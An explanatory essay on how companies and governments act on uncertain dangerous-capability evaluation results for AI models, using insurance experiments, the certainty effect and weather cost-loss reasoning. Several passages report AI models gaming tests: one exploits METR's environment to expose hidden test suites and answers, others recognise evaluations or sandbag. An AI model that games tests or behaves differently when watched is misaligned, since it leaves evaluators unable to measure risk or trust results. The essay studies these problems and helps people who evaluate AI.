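# How decision-makers respond to uncertain warnings from dangerous-capability evaluations

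## What a dangerous-capability evaluation can and cannot tell a decision-maker

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as assisting with a biological weapon or finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before a release, sometimes with outside evaluators, and use the results to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

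Decision-makers usually have to act on test results that don't settle whether a model is dangerous. A model is nearly ready, customers are waiting, and one batch of tests produces results more worrying than expected. For example, the model may have helped volunteers write a better laboratory protocol, or broken into a practice network that its predecessor could not. The testing team won't call the model either dangerous or safe. Extra monitoring would cost some money and annoy some legitimate users. Limiting access to vetted customers would cost more, delay could cost a great deal, and any of these measures might bring no benefit. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do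 not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

### Thresholds, frameworks and uplift

Many developers have tried to settle such questions in advance by publishing a frontier safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it must have stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. In their summary of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have security controls and safeguards in place. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then halt further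 development until the safeguards meet a matching standard.

OpenAI states those thresholds in words and the tests produce numbers, so somebody has to judge whether a given number meets the description. The thresholds also concern what a model can do, not how much harm will follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of company frameworks in general, arguing that they measure capabilities, which are a source of risk, rather than the risk itself. It contrasts them with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet give that kind of assurance for a frontier model.

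Uplift comes closer to the thing that matters. It means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

The people without the model still have search engines and ordinary reference works. A U of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and a U of 5 means that people with the model do five times as well as people without it. If the unaided group cannot do the task at all, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would give any such result the closest scrutiny. U does not show how often people succeed without the model. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a U of 5, but a decision-maker should probably not treat them alike.

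### From a score to a claim about harm

An evaluation score measures performance on the test's own items. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for misuse testing, reports its composite harm figure in rubric points per query, not as a calibrated probability of real-world harm. The gap between test performance and real-world risk is even larger in biology, because researchers who studied AI help with actual weapons work could breach national security law or the weapons conventions. They often use harmless stand-ins instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but this does not establish how far that ability carries over to making a pathogen. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking that a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks, and they give an R² above 0.25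 as an example of a passing mark. A stand-in could meet that threshold and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

A capable model also does not automatically make a person more capable. In one study of ordinary software work, experienced programmers using AI were 19% slower on complex tasks but believed it had sped them up. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a would-be attacker as needing enough expertise, money, materials, equipment and access before a particular harm becomes feasible. AI supplies some of these. The same model may leave a novice far short of being able to cause the harm but bring it within reach of a trained specialist with a laboratory.

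The guide also compares two results. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from chances, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the other group did.) But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure at the bench. AI may help people write protocols much more than it helps them carry them out. Alternatively, the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, and it tested models from mid-2025, which later ones have surpassed. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that underpowered studies dominate this literature. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. When a study finds no significant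 effect, they also want researchers to test whether the effect lies within bounds set beforehand. They argue for these standards because a missed danger in this field does more harm than a false alarm.

Harm also depends on someone wanting to cause it and trying, which no test of a model measures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) offers a partial correction, which multiplies a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common the situation is in real use and by the severity of the harm. One input is the share of real queries that used well-known tricks for getting a chatbot past its safeguards, which was about 1% of a million. That figure is useful for scaling a benchmark, but many of those users were presumably just curious, and it has little to do with how many people want to attack a power station. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum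 and colleagues (2026) judge the methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems to be immature.

The attempt has to succeed, against defenders, physical obstacles and the attacker's own mistakes, and the damage from a success may be small or enormous. Murray and colleagues put the whole chain into one product:

harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

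Analysts estimate each of the four factors first without AI and then with a model of a given benchmark score, and the difference is the model's contribution. Because the factors are multiplied together, their errors compound. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of 81 if all the errors point the same way. In practice the errors partly cancel, so the method samples thousands of combinations and reports a range.

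Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk for seven of them. For one of the nine, the researchers asked nine security experts how AI would change each factor. The answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the dollar damage than for the chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the other quantities have no such limit. Still, the experts disagreed most about parts of the chain that a capability test does not measure. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least settled for the most capable models. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which seems right.

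### Why scores come out too low, and too high

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. In one of their examples, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the originals. Tests can either overstate or understate a model's usefulness and risk, which makes the gap hard to correct for.

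A test understates a model's ability when the testers fail to draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws called buffer overflows. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A company that took the 5% as a measure of GPT-4 Turbo's ability would have underestimated the model, because the low score resulted from the test set-up.

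A model may also detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone tracking the problem by searching transcripts for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that it was going away.

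It is unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts results. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. But the paper finds no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, then carried out the hazardous instruction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that detection can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it detects a test or badly because it detects that nothing in the simulation has consequences. Most of this evidence is about how models choose to behave. For dangerous capabilities, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms,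 and researchers have so far seen it mainly in experiments. Evaluators do take the general problem seriously, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Scores can also be too high. If the test questions were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may be recalling answers, and most developers neither track nor disclose this. Test tasks are more likely than real ones to come with complete information and a clear finish. A practice network often has no staff to watch the logs or cut off an intruder partway through an attack. A model with internet access can sometimes identify the benchmark and look up its answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) observes that the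 score then reflects a mixture of web research and exploitation of the test.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit research group, ran into that last problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains for lay readers that this is not how long the model can run. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up, where METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the concealed test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code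 containing the expected answer.

So METR had to decide what a cheated task counts as, and METR (2026) published the result under each rule:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

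The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. There were few such tasks to begin with. Of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) listed when it enlarged the suite in January, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* likened the Sol result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR considered none of the three numbers for Sol robust.

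The correct scoring rule depends on the danger in question. Someone worried that a model could take over long software projects has good reason to count a stolen answer as a failure, since the model did not complete the project. Someone worried about hacking should hesitate to do so, because finding a hole in the test environment is close to the skill they are worried about. If a company had set its threshold at, say, 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule alone would have determined whether the safeguards applied.

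METR still did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this view on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That is a reasonable way to judge, but it means that the part of the evaluation relevant to the decision came from context and the developer's own figures, and hardly at all from the measurement.

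### "Has it", "cannot rule it out", "ruled out"

One clear success is enough to show that a model has a capability. Barnett and Thiergart call such a result a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least that much. To rule a capability out, a developer needs an upper bound, and they argue that evaluations cannot supply one because testers have no principled way to know whether they have found everything the model can do. They make a limited exception for misuse, where testers only need to draw out more of the model's capability than any attacker would. That may be feasible when the attackers are amateurs, but much less so when the attacker is a state.

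A rule-out judgement, the conclusion that a model is clearly below a threshold, is therefore less certain than its name suggests. It typically rests on the model failing at something well short of the dangerous task. When a developer cannot make this judgement, it says that it "cannot rule out" the capability, which is weaker than saying that the model has it. Anthropic took this position on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The phrase can describe anything from a model that has just started to pass the easy tests to one just short of proven danger, and it does not include a probability.

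Evaluations will probably more often leave developers unable to say whether a model has a dangerous capability. As models improve, they pass the easier tests, so developers can no longer use failure on those tests to rule the capability out. The evidence needed to establish that a model has the capability remains as expensive to collect as before, and in biology collecting some of it is illegal.

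How people interpret the verdict depends on their role and their access to information. A company's leaders can treat "cannot rule out" as a reason to apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, as developers have done. They can also question the testers and see the raw results. Some companies have internal review panels, advisory committees or trusts, which depend on what the company chooses to show them. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 give governments some information, but Bengio and colleagues stress that developers know much more than outsiders about their training data and internal tests. The public gets a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe how it was built and tested. A reader unfamiliar with the phrase "cannot rule out" could mistake it for an admission that the model can build weapons, or for a lawyer's disclaimer.

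Outside evaluators narrow this difference only somewhat. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed no conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is also no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

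## Why people hold out for complete protection

Someone who receives an inconclusive warning about a model can usually choose among several remedies, but none would remove the whole risk. Monitoring catches some misuse, and vetting customers keeps out some attackers. Psychologists have found that people often value such partial protection much less than its effect on the risk would justify. Some of the clearest evidence comes from studies of insurance, where researchers can set the odds and calculate what partial protection should be worth.

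### Insurance that might not pay

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a policy they called probabilistic insurance. Its premium was lower than that of ordinary insurance, but it covered a loss only some of the time. When it didn't cover a loss, the company returned the premium. Most of the students they asked did not want it, even though the standard theory of rational choice implies that, on the terms Kahneman and Tversky had set, a person who dislikes risk should have preferred it to ordinary insurance.

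The refund made the mathematics easy but the policy unrealistic, since a bankrupt insurer may have no money to return. *Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) dropped the refund and asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of catching fire each year. The median student would pay at most $700 a year for full cover. The students then priced an identical policy with a 1% chance that the company would refuse to pay after a fire. It would refuse if a random two-digit number matched the last two digits of the owner's social security number. The median student would pay at most $500 a year for this policy.

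A 1% chance of non-payment therefore took 29% off the price. Other groups and other risks gave similar results:

| Who answered | What they insured | Price of full cover | Median price with a 1% chance of non-payment | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
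| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

For the house, the price of full cover is the students' own median answer. For the car and the investment, the researchers set it.

Full cover for the cheaper house pays out an average of $625 a year (1/200 of $125,000), and the median student was willing to pay $75 more than that. The policy with the 1% gap pays out 99% as much on average, or $618.75, but the median student offered almost $120 less than that amount.

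### Why the cut should be about 1%

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a person multiplies the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. A person who dislikes risk minds each further dollar of loss more than the one before, so losing a $125,000 house is more than 125,000 times as bad to them as losing a dollar.

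It is tempting to think that such a person would want far more than 1% off, because an unpaid claim after a fire would be a disaster. But the price the person would pay for full cover already reflects how bad that disaster would be. Let p be the chance of a fire and r the chance that the company then fails to pay. Full cover removes a probability p of an uninsured fire. The probabilistic policy removes p × (1 − r), which is 99% as much when r is 1%. Expected utility gives every slice of probability the same weight, so the policy's benefit is also 99% as large. The premiums are small compared with the person's wealth, so a benefit 99% as large is worth about 99% of the money:

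x ≈ (1 − r) × y

Here y is the most the person would pay for full cover, and x is the most they would pay for the probabilistic policy. If y is $700, x is about $693.

Wakker and his co-authors also calculated the price exactly. They adjusted a common utility curve, the logarithm, so that the person would pay exactly $700 for full cover. The price of the probabilistic policy was then $692.9952, half a cent below the approximation. They also tried twenty utility curves, including some so steep that a dollar mattered 1,000 times as much after the loss as before it. The largest cut was 1.4%, so a strong dislike of losing one's house does not explain a cut of 29%.

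"Probabilistic Insurance" explains the preference for complete protection with prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. The theory replaces probabilities with "decision weights", and small probabilities get more weight than they should. Under a weighting formula that fits earlier experiments, a 1 in 200 chance of fire has a weight of about 5%, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fire that the insurer does not cover has a weight of about 1.2%. The remaining risk is a hundredth of the original, but people react as if it were almost a quarter of it. The formula implies that people would want a 23% cut in the premium to accept this risk, which is close to what they asked for.

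Wakker and colleagues also asked 57 business students to compare the policy that had a 1% chance of paying nothing with one that always paid 99% of the claim. Both remove 99% of the expected loss, so both have an efficacy (the share of expected harm that a remedy removes) of 0.99. The median student would pay 95% of the full price for the policy that always paid, but only 50% for the one that might pay nothing. If people judge AI safeguards the same way, they will give the least credit to those that can fail outright, such as a filter that works until somebody finds a way past it.

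Almost all insurance carries some risk of not paying out, because policies exclude wars and other events, and insurers sometimes go bankrupt. Customers accept this risk because sellers seldom mention it, and a policy loses much of its appeal once somebody states it. This gives AI developers an incentive to withhold failure rates, since a company that publishes its safeguard's failure rate may get less credit than one that just calls its safeguard robust.

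### Real certainty and apparent certainty

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used small gambles to isolate the appeal of certainty. They gave each choice to a different group of about 80 people, one in ten of whom played for real money. Offered a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the sure $30. Offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 58% chose the gamble for $45. The prizes are the same in both choices, and in both the larger prize is four-fifths as likely as the smaller one, so expected utility theory implies the same preference. But giving up certainty for an 80% chance puts people off more than going from 25% to 20%.

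Under the certainty effect, reducing an outcome's probability by the same factor matters more to people when the outcome was initially certain than when it was only probable.

Another group played a two-stage game. In the first stage, there was a 75% chance that the game would end with no prize. Players who reached the second stage got either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. Overall, they were choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Most people had preferred the $45 when given those odds directly, yet 74% chose the $30 in the two-stage game, almost as many as when the $30 was certain. Tversky and Kahneman named this the pseudocertainty effect. People treat an outcome as certain because it is certain within one stage or one case, although it is uncertain overall.

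*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes a test of the same effect with a vaccine. Half of the college students in the test read about a disease that would afflict 20% of the population and a vaccine that protected half of the people who took it. The other half read that the disease had two equally likely strains, each of which would afflict 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. Either way, vaccination cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%. But 57% of the students who read about complete protection against one strain said they would get vaccinated, compared with 40% of those who read about half protection.

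Slovic and his co-authors do not say how many students took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 17-point gap is. Li's *100% of anything looks good* found a similar effect in 470 participants, who preferred a vaccine that was 100% effective against the infections that cause 70% of cancer cases to one that was 70% effective against the infections that cause all of them.

A developer could describe an AI safeguard in either way. "Blocks every request about this family of viruses" would probably sound better than "halves the chance that a request for help with a virus succeeds", even if both stopped the same share of today's requests. The AI case is worse than the vaccine case in one respect, because an attacker who finds one route closed can deliberately try another, which a virus cannot do. Complete protection against one route may therefore be worth less than partial protection against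 all of them.

### When the cost is certain and the danger is not

Certainty also makes losses look worse. Tversky and Kahneman offered 150 people a choice between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is the same, but 87% preferred to gamble. A company that delays a model accepts a sure loss to avoid a larger one that may never happen, so its managers may also prefer to gamble. The comparison is imperfect because the people in the experiment would probably lose their gamble, whereas the danger behind an AI warning may be quite unlikely.

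Evidence is mixed on whether people give too much weight to unlikely dangers. Slovic and colleagues report that people in laboratory experiments tended to reject insurance against rare, large losses and preferred to insure against likely, small ones. The US government heavily subsidised flood insurance and still sold relatively few policies. When researchers asked people about their decisions, people said they tended not to worry about unlikely hazards. If they always gave small probabilities too much weight, they would buy plenty of insurance against rare disasters. Prospect theory does not settle the matter, since Tversky and Kahneman warn that their weighting function behaves erratically close to zero. Perhaps people overreact to a small probability when somebody gives them a number, as Wakker did, and otherwise ignore it.

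People also respond differently to a risk depending on the period they consider. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. A single car trip in the United States carried about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a fatal accident, but the chance of being killed over 50 years of driving was about 1%. In experiments, people who considered the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered one trip. AI companies usually decide on releases one model at a time, which resembles considering one trip.

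People also judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than harm they allow. In hypothetical decisions about vaccinating a child, some participants thought giving a vaccine that could cause harm was worse than withholding it, even though the vaccine reduced the overall risk. Participants were also more reluctant to vaccinate when they knew that a relevant fact was missing, such as whether the child belonged to a group that the vaccine might harm. This was true even though nobody could find out the fact and the overall probabilities were the same. An evaluation report that lists everything the testers could not establish may discourage action in the same way.

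### From students to boards

Most of these results come from individuals, often students, answering hypothetical questions. Wakker and his co-authors defend that method by arguing that nobody can run an experiment in which people really lose their houses. Some evidence also suggests that the results extend further. Money managers, who deal with risk for a living, wanted almost as large a cut as students did. Tversky and Kahneman found that university faculty and physicians, like students, changed their choice between two disease programmes when the description switched from lives saved to lives lost. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) gives examples from insurance markets which suggest that similar effects influence real purchases. These examples are weaker evidence than experiments, because customers may have had other reasons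 for what they bought.

Unlike a lone student, a board has analysts and several members who might notice that two descriptions mean the same thing, which may help. When Tversky and Kahneman presented two gambling decisions side by side, 73% of people chose a combination that was strictly worse than another available one. When they showed another group the totals for each combination, all 86 people chose the better one. So a board may well avoid the mistake if somebody works out the totals for it. The experiments give reason to suspect that a board will undervalue a partial remedy if nobody does, but they cannot show that any particular board has done so.

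### Blame for false alarms

Boards and governments would still have reasons to wait even if all their members were good at probability. One is that people who raise an alarm expect blame if nothing happens.

Psychologists asked 397 American adults to imagine being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Millions would die if the virus came and there was no vaccine, but the money would be wasted if it never came. Half of the participants read that a warning would carry their name, and half read that it would be anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average likelihood of warning was 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Average concern about blame was 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

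People were less willing to recommend the vaccine when their names were attached. The difference was about two-thirds of a point, and most of the named group did not refuse to warn. Doubts about whether the vaccine would work cannot explain the difference, because participants read that it would prevent all the harm.

The same psychologists found that 498 elected local officials in the United States wanted anonymity more when warning of a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when warning of a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They also surveyed 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but moderate one (averages of 3.56 and 2.96). Of all the participants, they are the most similar to the people who handle dangerous-capability evaluations.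 However, none of the experiments tested AI executives, and imagining a public warning is different from deciding whether to hold back a product.

The fear of blame is well founded. People, including judges and lawyers, considered a decision to warn less justified when the danger did not materialise, even if the warning had been reasonable at the time. An accurate warning of a 5% risk will look like a false alarm 19 times out of 20. In a well-known case, the United States ran a swine flu vaccination programme in 1976 to prepare for an epidemic that never came.

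In the experiment, people blamed warners less if the warners had made clear that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing. AI developers who say only that they "cannot rule out" a capability leave out that information. An evaluator who says "probably not, but perhaps one chance in twenty" would be easier to defend afterwards, although the number may be hard to justify.

### Voters, and warnings that nobody answers

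Elected officials face a similar problem with voters. Healy and Malhotra found in 2009 that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparing for one. Relief is visible, and its recipients are grateful. Successful preparation mostly prevents harm, and an official can seldom prove that the harm would otherwise have occurred.

*Warning Without Response*, a post by Monnier, Benett and colleagues for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a "warning-response gap" in conflict prevention. Systems for predicting conflict have improved, but their predictions rarely lead to timely political action. Governments and donors typically ask for more data and more certainty before they act, and existing crises take up their attention. Mandates are vague, agencies work separately, and nobody has settled which signal should trigger which response. The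 post concludes that the obstacle is an aversion to action rather than weak evidence, and attributes that aversion to poor incentives and a low tolerance for risk.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because some of the causes they list are reasonable grounds for hesitation. A system may detect the start of violence without showing what is driving it, which leaves officials unsure what would help. In some places nobody has the staff or equipment to respond quickly. Monnier and colleagues also cite an International Monetary Fund paper that found that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. If that is right, governments are passing up a very large return, but any such estimate depends on how many conflicts would have broken out without the spending, which nobody can observe.

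One proposal is to set clear thresholds for action in advance. AI developers have already tried this with their frontier safety frameworks. Agreeing on a threshold early removes one excuse for delay, but whoever judges whether an ambiguous result has crossed it still faces the same incentives.

### The case for waiting

Some hesitation is reasonable and doesn't come from bias or bad incentives. The students in the insurance experiments knew that the policy would pay 99 times out of 100, but nobody has such a precise figure for most AI safeguards, and some may have almost no effect. If one company restricts its model while a competitor sells an equally capable one, a determined attacker can use the competitor's. A filter might stop 95% of harmful attempts and still remove little of the expected harm, if the attempts it stops come from amateurs who would have failed anyway. A board might decline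 to pay for such a filter for that reason rather than because of the certainty effect.

Better evidence may also be only weeks away, since testers can improve the tools around a model, rescore disputed runs or bring in an outside team. Acting sooner could mean adopting a remedy that proves unnecessary or aimed at the wrong danger. This argument works only if someone is collecting the evidence and the result could change the decision. What the company does in the meantime also matters. If it holds the model back during testing, it bears the burden of the delay itself, but if it releases the model and waits to add restrictions, the public bears the risk. People call both "waiting", so an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other.

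Remedies also burden people who can object. A vaccine researcher who loses access to a model can name the experiment she had to abandon, while someone whom the restriction saved from an attack will never know it. This makes restrictions look worse than they are. But companies and governments also learn from objections when a restriction is doing damage, and a government in particular owes its reasons to the people it restricts. "We could not rule it out" is a weak reason because it applies to so many things.

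Finally, decision-makers have limited attention, and evaluators have limited credibility. Slovic and his co-authors argue that people who never ignored unlikely threats would be too burdened to live productively, and a company that treated every worrying score as an emergency would have a similar problem. An evaluator whose warnings have caused three expensive delays over dangers that weren't real will have trouble persuading the company to accept a fourth.

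These are good arguments for waiting for a particular piece of evidence, or for rejecting a remedy that probably does very little. Whether waiting is worthwhile in a given case depends on factors such as how soon the evidence will arrive and how much harm could happen first. But these arguments don't support rejecting a remedy just because it is incomplete, which is what most people did with probabilistic insurance.

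### The evidence dilemma and evidence-based policy

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early and waiting for proof both carry risks. Waiting does not resolve the dilemma when models change faster than researchers can study them, as happened with the trial of AI help with laboratory work. A government that insists on conclusive evidence about a model may get it only after people have moved on to a more capable one.

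Many people who want to avoid hasty rules call for "evidence-based" AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out that position fairly fully. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI. The report takes no position on any particular law, but it recommends targeted measures that balance the technology's benefits against its material risks, and a "trust but verify" approach to the companies.

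Bommasani and his co-authors define evidence broadly. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine has often prioritised randomised trials, but they consider the science of AI evaluation too immature for that standard. They therefore also accept modelling, simulations, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) and comparisons with past technologies. They explicitly reject limiting evidence to harms that have already happened, so they do not share the version of evidence-based policy that requires proof of harm before any rule. On their definition, a government can have an evidence-based reason to act on a danger that has never materialised.

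They also argue that early choices about a technology tend to last, as they did with the internet, and that some harms from AI could be irreversible. That favours acting early, while the choices are still open. But acting early is also risky, because a bad rule can last too.

Bommasani and colleagues' most useful answer is that some policies produce the evidence governments lack. They recommend disclosure requirements, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A government that adopts these can act while it learns. The measures are incomplete, and most of the information would arrive too late for a company whose model is due for release next week, but it would help with later models.

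Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence each remedy requires. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden, so a modest probability of serious harm can justify it. An order to withdraw a model from the market is much more burdensome and needs a stronger case. The same test result can therefore be sufficient for one remedy and far too weak for another, which people miss when they ask only whether the evidence is "sufficient".

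## When a partial remedy is worth its cost

How strong a warning must be to justify a remedy depends on what the remedy costs and how much harm it would prevent. Weather forecasting has a simple way to work this out. Meteorologists have long studied when protection is worth the expense, because road crews, fruit growers and airlines often have to pay for protection against weather that may never arrive.

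### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a road authority hears that ice may form overnight. Gritting the road costs C whether or not the ice comes. If the authority does nothing and ice forms, the damage costs L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper for the European weather centre ECMWF, sets out the possible results of such a choice in a table:

| | Ice forms | No ice forms |
|---|---|---|
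| Grit the road | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, and gritting always costs C. The authority should therefore grit when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L. Richardson traces the model to 1922, and *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, still applies it to forecasts of extreme weather.

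The probability that justifies action is often low. Richardson lists estimates of C ÷ L from real decisions: 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An authority with a ratio of 0.125 should grit when the chance of ice is above one in eight. When the chance is close to that threshold, about seven in eight grittings will be unnecessary, but the policy is still the cheapest available.

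The table assumes that gritting prevents all the damage. The US weather agency NOAA, in *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, allows for a "mitigated loss" that remains after someone takes protective action, and then assumes full protection to keep the model simple. Without that assumption, a remedy with efficacy e removes a share e of the expected harm and leaves the rest. Acting then costs C + (1 − e) × p × L on average, and doing nothing still costs p × L. Acting is cheaper when

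p × e × L > C

An efficacy below 1 raises the probability at which a remedy becomes worthwhile, but it doesn't rule the remedy out. If gritting prevented only half the damage, the authority's threshold would double, from 12.5% to 25%. Someone who rejects every remedy that might fail is treating an efficacy of 0.95 as 0. This misapplies the rule, though it can look like caution. A cautious person assigns a large value to the loss, L, which makes partial remedies easier to justify. The certainty effect pushes people to reject partial remedies, which leaves them with no protection.

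The rule minimises the average cost, which suits an authority that makes the same decision every winter night. Someone who fears a loss they could never recover from should act on weaker warnings. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a hypothetical month in which each day had a 1 in 30 chance of a damaging freeze and protection cost a tenth of the damage. A user trying to minimise the average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, while one trying to limit the largest total losses should accept them on 23%. The gap widens as the event becomes rarer, so following the average-cost rule probably leads to too little action against a rare catastrophe.

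### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's tests suggest that a new model may be dangerous. If it is, it will cause a loss of 1,000 unless someone takes precautions; otherwise it will cause no harm. The developer can monitor how people use the model, which costs 1 and removes 20% of the harm; restrict access to approved users, which costs 10 and removes 60%; or pause the release, which costs 60 and removes 95%. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, which is the cost of the remedy plus the expected harm that remains.

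| Choice | Cost | Efficacy | Total cost at probability p | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0 | 0 | 1,000p | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 800p | 9 | 41 | 161 |
| Restricted access | 10 | 0.6 | 10 + 400p | 14 | 30 | 90 |
| Pause | 60 | 0.95 | 60 + 50p | 60.5 | 62.5 | 70 |

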